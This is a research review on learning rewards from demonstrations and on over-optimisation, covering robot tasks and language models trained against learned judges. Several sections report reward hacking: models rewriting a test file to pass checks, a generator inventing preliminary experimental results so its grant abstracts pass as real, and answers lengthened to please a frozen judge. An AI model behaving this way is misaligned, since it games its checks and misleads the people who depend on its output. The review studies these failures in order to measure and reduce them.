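A reward can fit the demonstrations well and still contain errors that a policy learns to exploit. Liu and Zhang explained the poor results of the fixed reward in their experiments this way. The problem is usually called over-optimisation, and it occurs when the policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising during training while its true reward stalls or falls.

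A learned reward can predict rankings well if it is accurate on typical behaviour, because errors on rare behaviour hardly affect its overall accuracy. Those errors matter much more once a policy is trained on the reward, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which can include behaviour that scores highly only because of an error.

### Picking the best of N candidates

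Suppose a program writes N candidate answers and we keep the one with the highest learned score. True quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is true quality plus an independent random error with the same standard deviation. The winner is usually a good answer whose score was also raised by error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much of the winner's score is true quality. On average, that fraction equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, which is one half here.

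We can now add a rare fault. One candidate in 1,000 has a feature that the reward badly overrates, so the candidate scores 10 although its true quality is −5.

| Candidates | Winner's average score, random errors only | Winner's true quality, random errors only | Winner's true quality, with the rare fault |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
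| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −2.32 |

With random errors alone, more candidates always help, though true quality rises only half as much as the score. With the fault, true quality peaks between 40 and 50 candidates and then falls. Among 1,000 candidates there is a 63% chance of at least one faulty answer, and a faulty answer always scores highest. Testing the reward on random pairs of answers would hardly reveal the fault, because only about one pair in 500 includes a faulty answer. The reward would rank 75% of pairs correctly without the fault and 74.85% with it.

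### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score as the true reward.

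They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which is zero for identical policies and grows as the new policy favours outputs that used to be rare. Picking the best of $N$ responses gives $K = \log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$. Writing $d$ for $\sqrt{K}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

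The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later damage. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$N$ gain peaks at $d = 2$, with about 150 candidates, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million candidates. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-$N$ can, though at the same divergence it had improved less and over-optimised less.

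The best-of-$N$ formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It did not raise the true reward reached at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

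Direct methods such as DPO have the same problem, even though they don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of directly trained policies, as judged by GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $M$ comparisons the gain over the starting policy is at most

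$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of $m$ random draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The number of candidates in best-of-$N$ should therefore grow no faster than in proportion to the number of comparisons.

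To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. For each number of comparisons $M$ between 600 and 300,000, they measured the highest true reward that best-of-$N$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192. When the labels contained no noise, the peak grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97 to 99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted nearly as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the two could not be distinguished from the smallest reward model's results.

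The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so a comparison contains no information about responses outside the data. This rules out the extrapolation that T-REX relies on. In the experiment, however, all the test responses were new, so the reward models must have generalised to some extent, and the gains still grew very slowly. The experiment only selected or reweighted existing responses, whereas a policy that keeps training can produce responses unlike any in the sample, which gives it more opportunities to find errors in the learned reward.

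### Accurate rankings from the wrong features

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly an accurate reward can fail in robotics. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers recorded a trained expert with varying amounts of random noise added, much as in D-REX, but ranked the recordings by the true reward. They learned a reward for each task from 52,326 ranked pairs, then trained a policy on that reward. The table compares these policies with policies trained on the true reward.

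| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward: policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward: policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success rate: policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate: policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

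The failed policies had higher learned rewards than the successful ones, so the failures came from errors in the rewards rather than from the reinforcement learning. In nearly all recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the head. In the recordings of the reaching task, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, and the policy folded the arm and spun it. The learned reward correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of successful reaching, but those recordings contained nothing like the spinning.

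Tien and colleagues found that a reward with higher validation accuracy can produce a worse policy. With noisy rankings, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

Missing information also caused failures. When the learner couldn't observe the food, the learned reward led the robot to spill it and then bring an empty spoon to the mouth, and the success rate was 4%. A policy trained on the true reward couldn't observe the food either, but it succeeded 99% of the time. The reward was harder to learn than the behaviour in this case because only the reward depended on the missing information.

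Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the distance to the mouth is relevant and the learned reward used it incorrectly. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for moving away from the training data. Performance got worse, because the penalty came from a learned classifier, which the policy also exploited.

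### Training the policy without practice

An engineer who can run the policy will notice a spinning arm and can collect new rankings that include it. In the fully offline case, nobody sees the policy act before it goes into use, and the learner also has to estimate where unfamiliar actions lead. Most offline methods therefore use pessimism, which means treating whatever the data don't cover as bad.

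Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, which Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, propose, uses expert demonstrations and a second set of recordings that show where actions lead. The second set doesn't have to show expert behaviour. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. In practice this is a group of models trained on the same recordings.
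2. Give each state-action pair a penalty $U(s,a)$ based on how uncertain the models are about it, for example how much their predictions disagree.
3. Improve the policy inside the world model. It collects the current learned reward plus the penalty, which is negative, and a bonus for randomness.
4. Update the reward to make the expert's recorded actions more likely under the policy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

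The policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their long-run value, so the log-likelihood of the expert's actions simplifies. If the world model is accurate where the expert goes, it equals

$$\text{expert's total of } (r+U) \;-\; \text{best total achievable in the world model},$$

where both totals are discounted and the second includes the bonus for randomness. Apart from the penalty and the world model, this is the comparison between demonstrator and rival policy in Ho and Ermon's version of IRL, and step 4 adjusts the reward in the same way.

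Suppose the current reward in the grid mistakenly gives 0.8 for a cell that no recording enters. The policy would head there without a penalty, but a penalty of −1 brings the total to −0.2, so the policy stays away. Step 4 corrects the reward only for pairs that the policy or the expert visits, so the 0.8 may never change. A new policy trained on the same reward without the penalty could still exploit the error.

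Zeng and colleagues prove that the second set of recordings only has to cover the state-action pairs that the expert visits, which takes far less data than covering everything. Given enough such data, the expert's actions are almost as likely under the learned reward as under the best reward the method could have found. But a reward that only scores how often the expert takes each action can also make those actions highly likely, so the guarantee doesn't show that the learned reward is right or that a policy trained on it would beat the expert.

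Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, does without the world model and the separate policy. The method learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action directly from the recordings, with an extra loss of

$$\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a') \;-\; Q(s,a_{\text{recorded}}).$$

If the recorded action and two others each have a value of 1 and a fourth action has a value of 5, this loss is 4.05. Lowering the fourth value to 1 reduces the loss to 1.39. Training therefore lowers high values for unrecorded actions, which applies pessimism to the values instead of to a world model.

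The reward update then sets $r(s,a)$ close to $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the next state. Without the extra loss, a perfectly fitted $Q$ would make that difference equal to the current reward, so the reward would never change. The reward must therefore be learned from the contrast between recorded actions and other actions, which is also what a behavioural clone learns from.

With one expert demonstration, BiCQL-ML did better than behavioural cloning and two occupancy-matching methods on three of four simulated robots. But Park trained the test policies in the simulator, so only the reward learning was offline. Behavioural cloning failed on all four robots, unlike the version with weight decay in *Rethinking ValueDice*.

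### What fixed data can settle about the reward

Even unlimited offline data may leave the feasible reward set unknown. To tell whether the expert is optimal under some reward, a learner has to know where the alternatives to the expert's actions lead, and the recordings may never include them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that the feasible set can't be learned in this situation. They replace it with two sets that can:

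- The inner set contains the rewards under which the expert is optimal whatever the unrecorded actions do.
- The outer set contains the rewards under which the expert is optimal for at least one possibility about what those actions do.

The true feasible set lies between the two, and no learnable pair of sets fits it more tightly.

If the learner has only the 18-step recording, the inner set contains both the path reward and the reward that gives 0 for recorded actions and −1 for everything else, because the demonstrator already earns the maximum under each. These two rewards mark what the demonstrator did. The demonstrator was pursuing the reward for entering the goal, but the learner can't certify that reward from the recording, so it belongs only to the outer set. For all the learner knows, some unrecorded move in the starting corner leads straight to the goal, for a return of 1 instead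 of 0.17.

Recordings of aimless wandering that cover every action in every cell would make the two sets equal and certify the goal reward, but the other two rewards would also stay in the set.

With finite data, the estimated sets can be wrong, so Lazzati and colleagues propose an algorithm, PIRLO, that shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one until, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them. An engineer can use these sets to check a hand-written reward. A reward in the inner set is compatible with the expert's behaviour, and a reward outside the outer set is not. For a reward in between, the data are insufficient to decide.

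### Good performance with wrong rewards

The standard benchmarks are a seriously flawed test of whether a learned reward is good enough for offline training, because agents can do well on many of their datasets with a wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms after replacing the true reward with zeros, random numbers or its own negative. On many datasets the agents still did well. With Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they often beat both a clone and the average recording, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. A policy can therefore surpass its demonstrators' average with a reward that contains no information about the task.

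The explanation is pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic learner tries to stay where it has data for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. In Hopper, a recording stops when the robot falls over, so the longer recordings tend to be good. A policy that stays where it has data therefore also avoids falling.

The same thing could happen in the grid. Suppose the data are recordings of aimless wandering that stop after 30 steps unless the agent reaches the goal, where it stays forever. Even if the reward is zero everywhere, a learner that treats the end of the data as the worst possible outcome can avoid it only by entering the goal and staying there.

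Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given while staying within the data. The choice of reward therefore hardly matters if every policy that stays within the data is good, as when an optimal policy produced all the recordings. When trained on expert data with wrong rewards, the algorithms did reach expert level for two of the three robots tested.

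Wrong rewards did much worse when the data included both good and bad ways to survive. All recordings of the running robot HalfCheetah have the same length, so length does not indicate quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards at best matched the clone in most cases. On varied recordings from many policies, they also did worse than policies trained on the true reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) similarly reports that many standard tasks hardly needed a reward, but that performance dropped significantly in a maze where the agent travels to randomly chosen goals.

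These results imply that diverse data allow a better policy if the learned reward is right, but a worse one if it is wrong. Collecting narrow, well-chosen data protects against a bad reward but limits how far a policy can surpass the demonstrators.

### A case where the learned reward mattered

*TROFI*, which applies T-REX to fixed datasets, provides contrary evidence. The study used the TD3+BC algorithm to train policies offline on the learned reward, then repeated the training with the true reward, a constant reward of zero and random rewards. The table gives normalised scores, where higher is better.

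| Reward used in training | Total over 12 robot datasets | HalfCheetah, mixed-quality data | 3D game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned from rankings | 1,017.4 | 92.5 | 34.5 |
| True | 992.0 | 88.9 | 34.4 |
| Constant | 436.0 | 40.0 | 33.1 |
| Random | 300.2 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| None (clone) | 582.6 | 67.6 | 33.8 |

The learned reward clearly did better than the constant reward on the robot datasets. In the 3D game, where a character has to find its way through a city, the constant reward did almost as well, so that result is little evidence for reward learning.

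The total for the constant reward may be misleadingly low. On expert data for HalfCheetah, the policy trained on it scored 10.9, compared with 105.2 for the clone, while all five algorithms in Li and colleagues' study reached expert level there with wrong rewards. The cause may be TD3+BC, which balances the estimated value of an action against its closeness to the recorded action, after dividing the values by their average size. With a reward of zero, the correct values are all zero, so the division could magnify random errors in the network until they outweigh the pull towards the recorded actions. If so, the clone is the fairer baseline, and the learned reward still beat it by a wide margin.

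The learned reward did better than the true one, which is more surprising. This is partly because the study reports each dataset's result for whichever share of recordings worked best when ranked. If it had ranked the same share on every dataset, the total over the 12 robot datasets would have been between 960 and 987, slightly below the true reward's 992.

On some datasets the learned reward was also easier to train on. With recordings of a partly trained HalfCheetah policy, the new policy's value estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual discounted rewards when it was trained on the learned reward, and 0.14 when it was trained on the true reward. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one improved the policy, although rescaling adds no information about the task. A policy's score therefore depends partly on how well the reward suits the training algorithm, as well as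 on whether it expresses the right goal.

The study ranked the recordings by their true returns, so the reward was learned from almost ideal information. Swapping 20% of the ranked recordings at random lowered the score on the mixed-quality HalfCheetah data only from 92.5 to 90.0. On a set of robot-hand tasks, policies trained offline scored a total of 128 with the learned reward and 124 with the true reward, while cloning scored 707. A better reward could not have closed that gap, because the offline algorithm failed even with the true reward.

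### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark can show that a learned reward mattered only by comparing it with rewards that contain no useful information. Researchers should train the same offline algorithm on the learned reward, the true reward, a constant, random numbers and the negated true reward, and include a well-tuned behavioural clone. The learned reward's contribution is how much better its policy performs than the best of the uninformative alternatives. Researchers should repeat the comparison with at least one other pessimistic algorithm, because TD3+BC may handle constant rewards badly.

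The data must also cover several ways of behaving, some much better than others. Li and colleagues propose measuring this with the score $J^*/(J^*-J)$, where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J$ is the lowest true return among policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. With $J^* = 100$, the score is 10 if $J = 90$ and 1.25 if $J = 20$. Only a dataset with a low score is a good test of reward learning. The mixed-quality HalfCheetah data are a reasonable choice, because the recordings all have the same length and Li and colleagues found that performance on these data fell as the reward got further from the true one.

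Researchers should choose all settings, including how many recordings to rank and when to stop training, without looking at the true reward. They should then report the learned and true rewards of both the final policy and the best recording. If the policy beats that recording on the learned reward but not on the true one, it has exploited an error in the learned reward, however accurately that reward ranked the held-out pairs.

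## Language models trained on rewards learned from reference answers

Demonstrations for language models usually consist of questions paired with reference answers that somebody considers good. The standard way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. Several recent methods instead learn a reward from the answers and train the model on it. Because a language model can easily generate new answers, these methods can keep correcting the reward as those answers reveal its errors, which a learner with only fixed recordings cannot do.

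In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) report evidence that a model can learn more from a learned reward than from fine-tuning on the same answers. They fine-tuned a small model on 20,000 products of four-digit numbers, and it got 0.5% of new products right. When they used their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), to train the same model on a reward learned from the same products, it got 94.9% right.

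### How the training loop works

RAL uses two language models. The generator receives a question, writes some reasoning and then gives an answer. The judge receives the question and one answer, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference rather than the generator's own. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes several answers to each question (eight in most of the experiments).
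2. The judge's estimate for each answer becomes its reward. Answers in the wrong format get zero.
3. Reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward for that question and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes outputs with positive results more likely and outputs with negative results less likely.
4. The judge trains on a new batch of reference answers and generated ones.

The references contain no reasoning, so the generator learns to reason only from the scores the judge gives its answers. Bou and colleagues pause the judge's training if it becomes too accurate, because a judge that scores every generated answer near zero gives the generator nothing to learn from.

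The loop is essentially GAIL with a whole answer as a single action, so the formula for GAIL's best discriminator applies. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which is always the reference, and the generator currently gives it with probability $p$. The best judge then scores the correct answer at $1/(1+p)$ and every wrong answer at 0. If $p$ is 0.25, the correct answer scores 0.8. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes their scale, so training with this judge would be the same as training with a program that checks the answers exactly.

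Real judges start far from perfect, and Bou and colleagues suggest that their training works as a curriculum. For 4,321 × 8,765, a judge might first learn to reject answers with the wrong number of digits. Once the generator stops making such mistakes, only subtler ones separate its answers from the references. The judge could then learn to reject 37,873,562 because the last digits of the two factors, 1 and 5, multiply to 5, so the product must end in 5.

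### Three tasks with known answers

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks where a program can check the answers, but used the checker only to measure RAL's results. The first was multiplication. In the second, Countdown-Code, the model edits a short Python file so that an expression combines three or four given numbers to make a target number. In the third, the model reads a molecule's structure in a text notation and gives its formula. For example, the answer for CCO (ethanol) is C2H6O. The generators had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively.

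| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the generator | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, largest judge tested | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| Exact checker | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Exact checker multiplied by a judge's score | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |

The figures for multiplication and molecular formulas are percentages of correct answers. Those for Countdown-Code are average scores out of 100, where a readable submission that fails still gets 20 points. If every submission was readable, fine-tuning solved about 31% of the puzzles and the best version of RAL solved about 85%.

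RAL matched the exact checker on the first two tasks. Its leads of one and two points are within the margins of error, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer. They also report each method's best result on the held-out questions at any point in training. Someone without a checker would need another way to decide when to stop.

On molecular formulas, RAL beat the checker by almost 14 points. A checker that scores answers only 1 or 0 gives no signal when all eight answers to a question are wrong. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, that happens for 43% of questions. An imperfect judge can still give wrong answers different scores, and in this task its scores tended to be higher for formulas with fewer wrong atoms. Fine-tuning beat both RAL and the checker, so errors in the learned reward can't be the only reason RAL did worse than fine-tuning.

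Judge size mattered most in Countdown-Code. Training with small judges stalled or made performance worse, while training with the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook training with the exact checker after 4,000 steps. That judge is almost 19 times as large as the generator and has knowledge of arithmetic that was unavailable to the fine-tuned model. Judges the same size as the generator therefore give a fairer comparison with fine-tuning, and they still produced large gains over it on two of the three tasks.

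The judges also had help from their instructions, which described the multiplication references as exact products and listed the rules for a valid Countdown-Code solution. Multiplication doesn't need a judge when references are available, because a program can compare each generated product with the reference. A learned reward is more useful where many different answers are good.

### When no program can check the answer

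Bou and colleagues' most realistic test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. The generator had 32 billion parameters and received only a proposal's title. The judge had 235 billion parameters, and the references were nearly 20,000 real abstracts. After the generator was trained, evaluators saw a title with its real abstract and a generated one, and tried to identify which was generated. The human evaluators all had or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field. The table shows how often evaluators picked the real abstract by mistake, so 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

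| Writer of the generated abstract | Human evaluators | Average of five language models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generator after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| Generator after fine-tuning | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

RAL clearly made the abstracts harder for language models to recognise. The evidence from people is weaker, because the 55% figure has a margin of error of nine points and the generator had already reached 44% before training.

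A proposal can also look real without being good. One generated abstract misled all five language models and most of the human evaluators. It reported preliminary studies in which a new treatment protected mice from kidney injury better than a leading drug candidate. The generator had only the title, so it made these studies up. In a real proposal, preliminary results are evidence that the project could work. The learned reward can favour mentioning such results whether or not they exist, because the judge sees only the text. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the generator and the judge real results in future work.

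### Judges that stop learning

In another experiment, Bou and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. All 5,000 references came from medicine and biology. When the judge kept training, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical, and they were about as varied at the end as at the start.

For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the same generator against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a real one, and its instructions named the field. The generator received a reward of 1 whenever Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. They classify this topic as environmental toxicology rather than biomedicine. This is over-optimisation, because the generator learned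 to produce a kind of abstract that Haiku often misclassified as real, and Haiku was not updated to correct the error.

The two judges also differed in that Haiku gave yes-or-no verdicts and had not trained on the references. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) provides a cleaner test with PARED, a method developed for chat answers. PARED's judge uses only eight numbers for each answer: another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and the answer's length. It combines them in a simple formula, so an engineer can see what it rewards.

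Starting from the same fine-tuned model, Wiliński and colleagues ran PARED with a frozen judge and with one they kept refitting. The frozen judge had learned to score longer answers as more like the demonstrations. Under it, average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the judge tended to rate the model's answers as more typical of the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. With refitting, average length stayed near 648 tokens.

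Another language model then compared the answers with those the model gave before fine-tuning. Leaving out ties, it preferred the answers from the model trained with refitting 85.8% of the time and those from the model trained with the frozen judge 58.1% of the time. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the eight features, the figures were 84.6% and 83.7%. Refitting therefore mattered when the judge had an error that the model could exploit, and the readable formula showed what that error was.

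*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with length. When its judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. Training became steadier when the judge read short summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

Their method, VARL, also uses a checker. An answer that passes the check gets the judge's score as its reward, and one that fails gets no reward, however closely it resembles a demonstration. The judge can compensate for a flaw in the checker. In Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, a model could pass by rewriting the test file, and 10% of the demonstrations did so. After fine-tuning, models trained with the checker alone cheated more than 96% of the time. With VARL, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles solved properly rose from 20%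 to 60%.

Damani and colleagues suggest that cheating falls because, once it is common, the judge can use it to recognise the model's answers. If half of the model's answers and 10% of the demonstrations involve cheating, the best possible judge gives a cheating answer a score of only $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or about 0.17.

### Does the gain come from the reward or from the reasoning?

Another possible explanation for much of RAL's advantage over fine-tuning (94.9% against 0.5%) is that RAL's generator could write up to 2,048 tokens, including its working. Few people could multiply four-digit numbers without writing anything down, but fine-tuning on answers alone trains a model to state the product immediately, and Bou and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with reasoning switched off.

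The other results fit this explanation. Training with the exact checker, which also trains the model's reasoning, did about as well as RAL on multiplication. Fine-tuning did best on molecular formulas, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may matter less.

To find out what the judge contributes, researchers need to compare training with a judge to other ways of training a model to reason from the same answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) includes two such comparisons. In its method, RARO, a single model serves as both generator and judge. The judge sees a generated answer next to the reference, reasons about them, and either picks one as the reference or declares a tie. The generator gets partial reward for a tie.

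One alternative asks the original model to write reasoning that leads to each reference answer, then fine-tunes it on the reasoning and the answer together. The other uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. Cai and colleagues compared the methods on general mathematics problems, poetry writing, and puzzles that require making 24 from four numbers. They used GPT-5 to compare each generated poem with the human original.

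| Method | Making 24 (1.5 billion parameters) | Mathematics (7 billion) | Wins against human poems (7 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning on self-written reasoning and answers | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Reward for making the reference probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
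| Exact checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

In mathematics, RARO beat fine-tuning by 15.2 points. The better of the two alternatives beat fine-tuning by 7.0 points without a judge, so training the model to reason may account for nearly half of RARO's advantage. The remaining 8.2 points are better evidence for the learned reward. On the puzzles and poems, neither alternative beat fine-tuning, so reasoning alone was not enough to improve on it.

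However, RARO needs enough tokens to reason. With a limit of 256 tokens, it solved 33.1% of the puzzles, while the fine-tuned model solved 40.7% at every limit. RARO matched the fine-tuned model at 512 tokens and reached 61.3% at 4,096. The judge also needed to reason. Without reasoning, it declared a tie every time, and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning. RAL's judges worked with one-token verdicts, so not every design needs a judge that reasons.

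A more direct way to deal with the problem is to fine-tune on the experts' reasoning too. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares models fine-tuned this way with R-AIRL, a method that learns to score the reasoning as well as the answer from the same written solutions. With one score per solution, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On school arithmetic problems, it won by 14 to 16 points with all three models. The other four wins were by less than two points, within the margins of error, and the two losses were by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

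R-AIRL has a different advantage, though, because when it trains its judge, it labels a generated solution as good if the final answer matches the expert's. For a question with one right answer, this matching is a nearly exact check of correctness. When Fanconi and colleagues left it out in a test with a smaller model, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 56% to 31%. The large gains on arithmetic therefore don't show what a judge can learn from demonstrations without checking answers.

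PARED avoids the problem differently, because its models answer chat messages without a separate reasoning stage. Wiliński and colleagues measured how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. The rate was 79.0% for fine-tuning alone, 72.1% for PARED used instead of fine-tuning, and 85.8% for PARED used after it. Direct preference optimisation, with the demonstrations as the preferred answers, reached 82.0% from the same fine-tuned model, which means that much of the improvement did not require an explicit reward.

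PARED also benefits from helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which come from a larger language model. With this model, training on those ratings alone after fine-tuning reached 73.8%, less than PARED, so the demonstrations contributed something. But with another model, the ratings alone reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%.

Damani and colleagues provide the clearest negative result. They trained models to fix bugs in Python programs, and every method allowed reasoning before the corrected code. Training on the judge's score alone kept the edits small, like human edits, but did not increase the share of correct fixes. Adding the checker raised that share from 50% to 65%. The small size of human edits was directly visible to the judge, whereas the correctness of each fix had to be inferred.

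Their judge alone also did little to improve accuracy on Countdown-Code, although RAL succeeded on a similar version. RAL's references were all valid, its judge's instructions listed the rules, and its best judge was far larger than the generator. Any of these could explain the difference.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could let the original model reason through multiplication problems, keep only the attempts that reach the reference product, and fine-tune it on those. If the fine-tuned model did as well as RAL, the gain would come from training the reasoning, and no judge would be needed.

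### Using the reward after training

Fine-tuning produces only a model, while the other methods also produce a reward that can score new answers. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and kept the one with the highest learned reward. This was more accurate than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, came where training had gone badly and there was the most room to improve. Rewards from one model or dataset also helped to choose among another model's answers in all 18 combinations they tried. Using RARO's judge to run a knockout tournament between 16 answers similarly raised the larger model's accuracy in mathematics from 57.8% to 68.4%.

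R-AIRL's reward can also help locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a wrong number or operator into correct arithmetic solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. But the judge had been trained on solutions with the same kinds of inserted errors, so the test doesn't show how well it would find other kinds.

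### Better than fine-tuning, but not better than the authors

To surpass the demonstrators here, a policy must do better than the reference answers, not just better than a model fine-tuned to clone them. On multiplication, every reference is correct, so no method could exceed them, and RAL falls short at 94.9%. The Countdown-Code references are also all correct, because GPT-5.5 wrote them and Bou and colleagues discarded any that failed the check.

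None of these models was shown to surpass its demonstrators in open-ended writing, although there is room to do so. RARO's poems won 25% of comparisons with the human originals. VARL raised the win rate of generated stories against human ones from 2% to 22%, still far below the 50% that would indicate equal quality. PARED's 85.8% win rate is against the model it started from, not GPT-5.1, which wrote its demonstrations.

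Only the grant abstracts have a figure above 50%, and for those, the evaluators judged which abstract was real, not which proposed better science. An outstanding generated abstract could do badly on this test if evaluators could tell from its quality that it was generated.

VARL improved on its demonstrations in one respect. Its model cheated on 1% of the Countdown-Code puzzles, compared with 10% in the demonstrations. But the model solved only 60% of the puzzles properly, and it had the help of a checker.

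Like GAIL, training on a judge's score alone can do no better than the demonstrators' average. Suppose that for some multiplication question, 80% of the reference answers are right and 20% contain the same mistake. If the generator always gives the right answer, the best possible judge scores that answer at $0.8/(0.8+1)$, or 0.44. The mistake would score 1, because only the references contain it. Further training would push the generator towards making the mistake 20% of the time.

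## What carries a policy past its demonstrators?

A policy that makes its demonstrators' mistakes as often as they do can't beat their average. A policy can improve on that average by leaving the mistakes out, which doesn't require a learned reward. It can also gain from a more capable body, faster execution or further practice. When a policy trained on a learned reward outperforms its demonstrators, the reward explains only the part of the gain that these other causes don't.

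### Voting out individual mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in records of human chess games. Some of the networks reached higher ratings than any player in their training data, although nobody had trained them to win.

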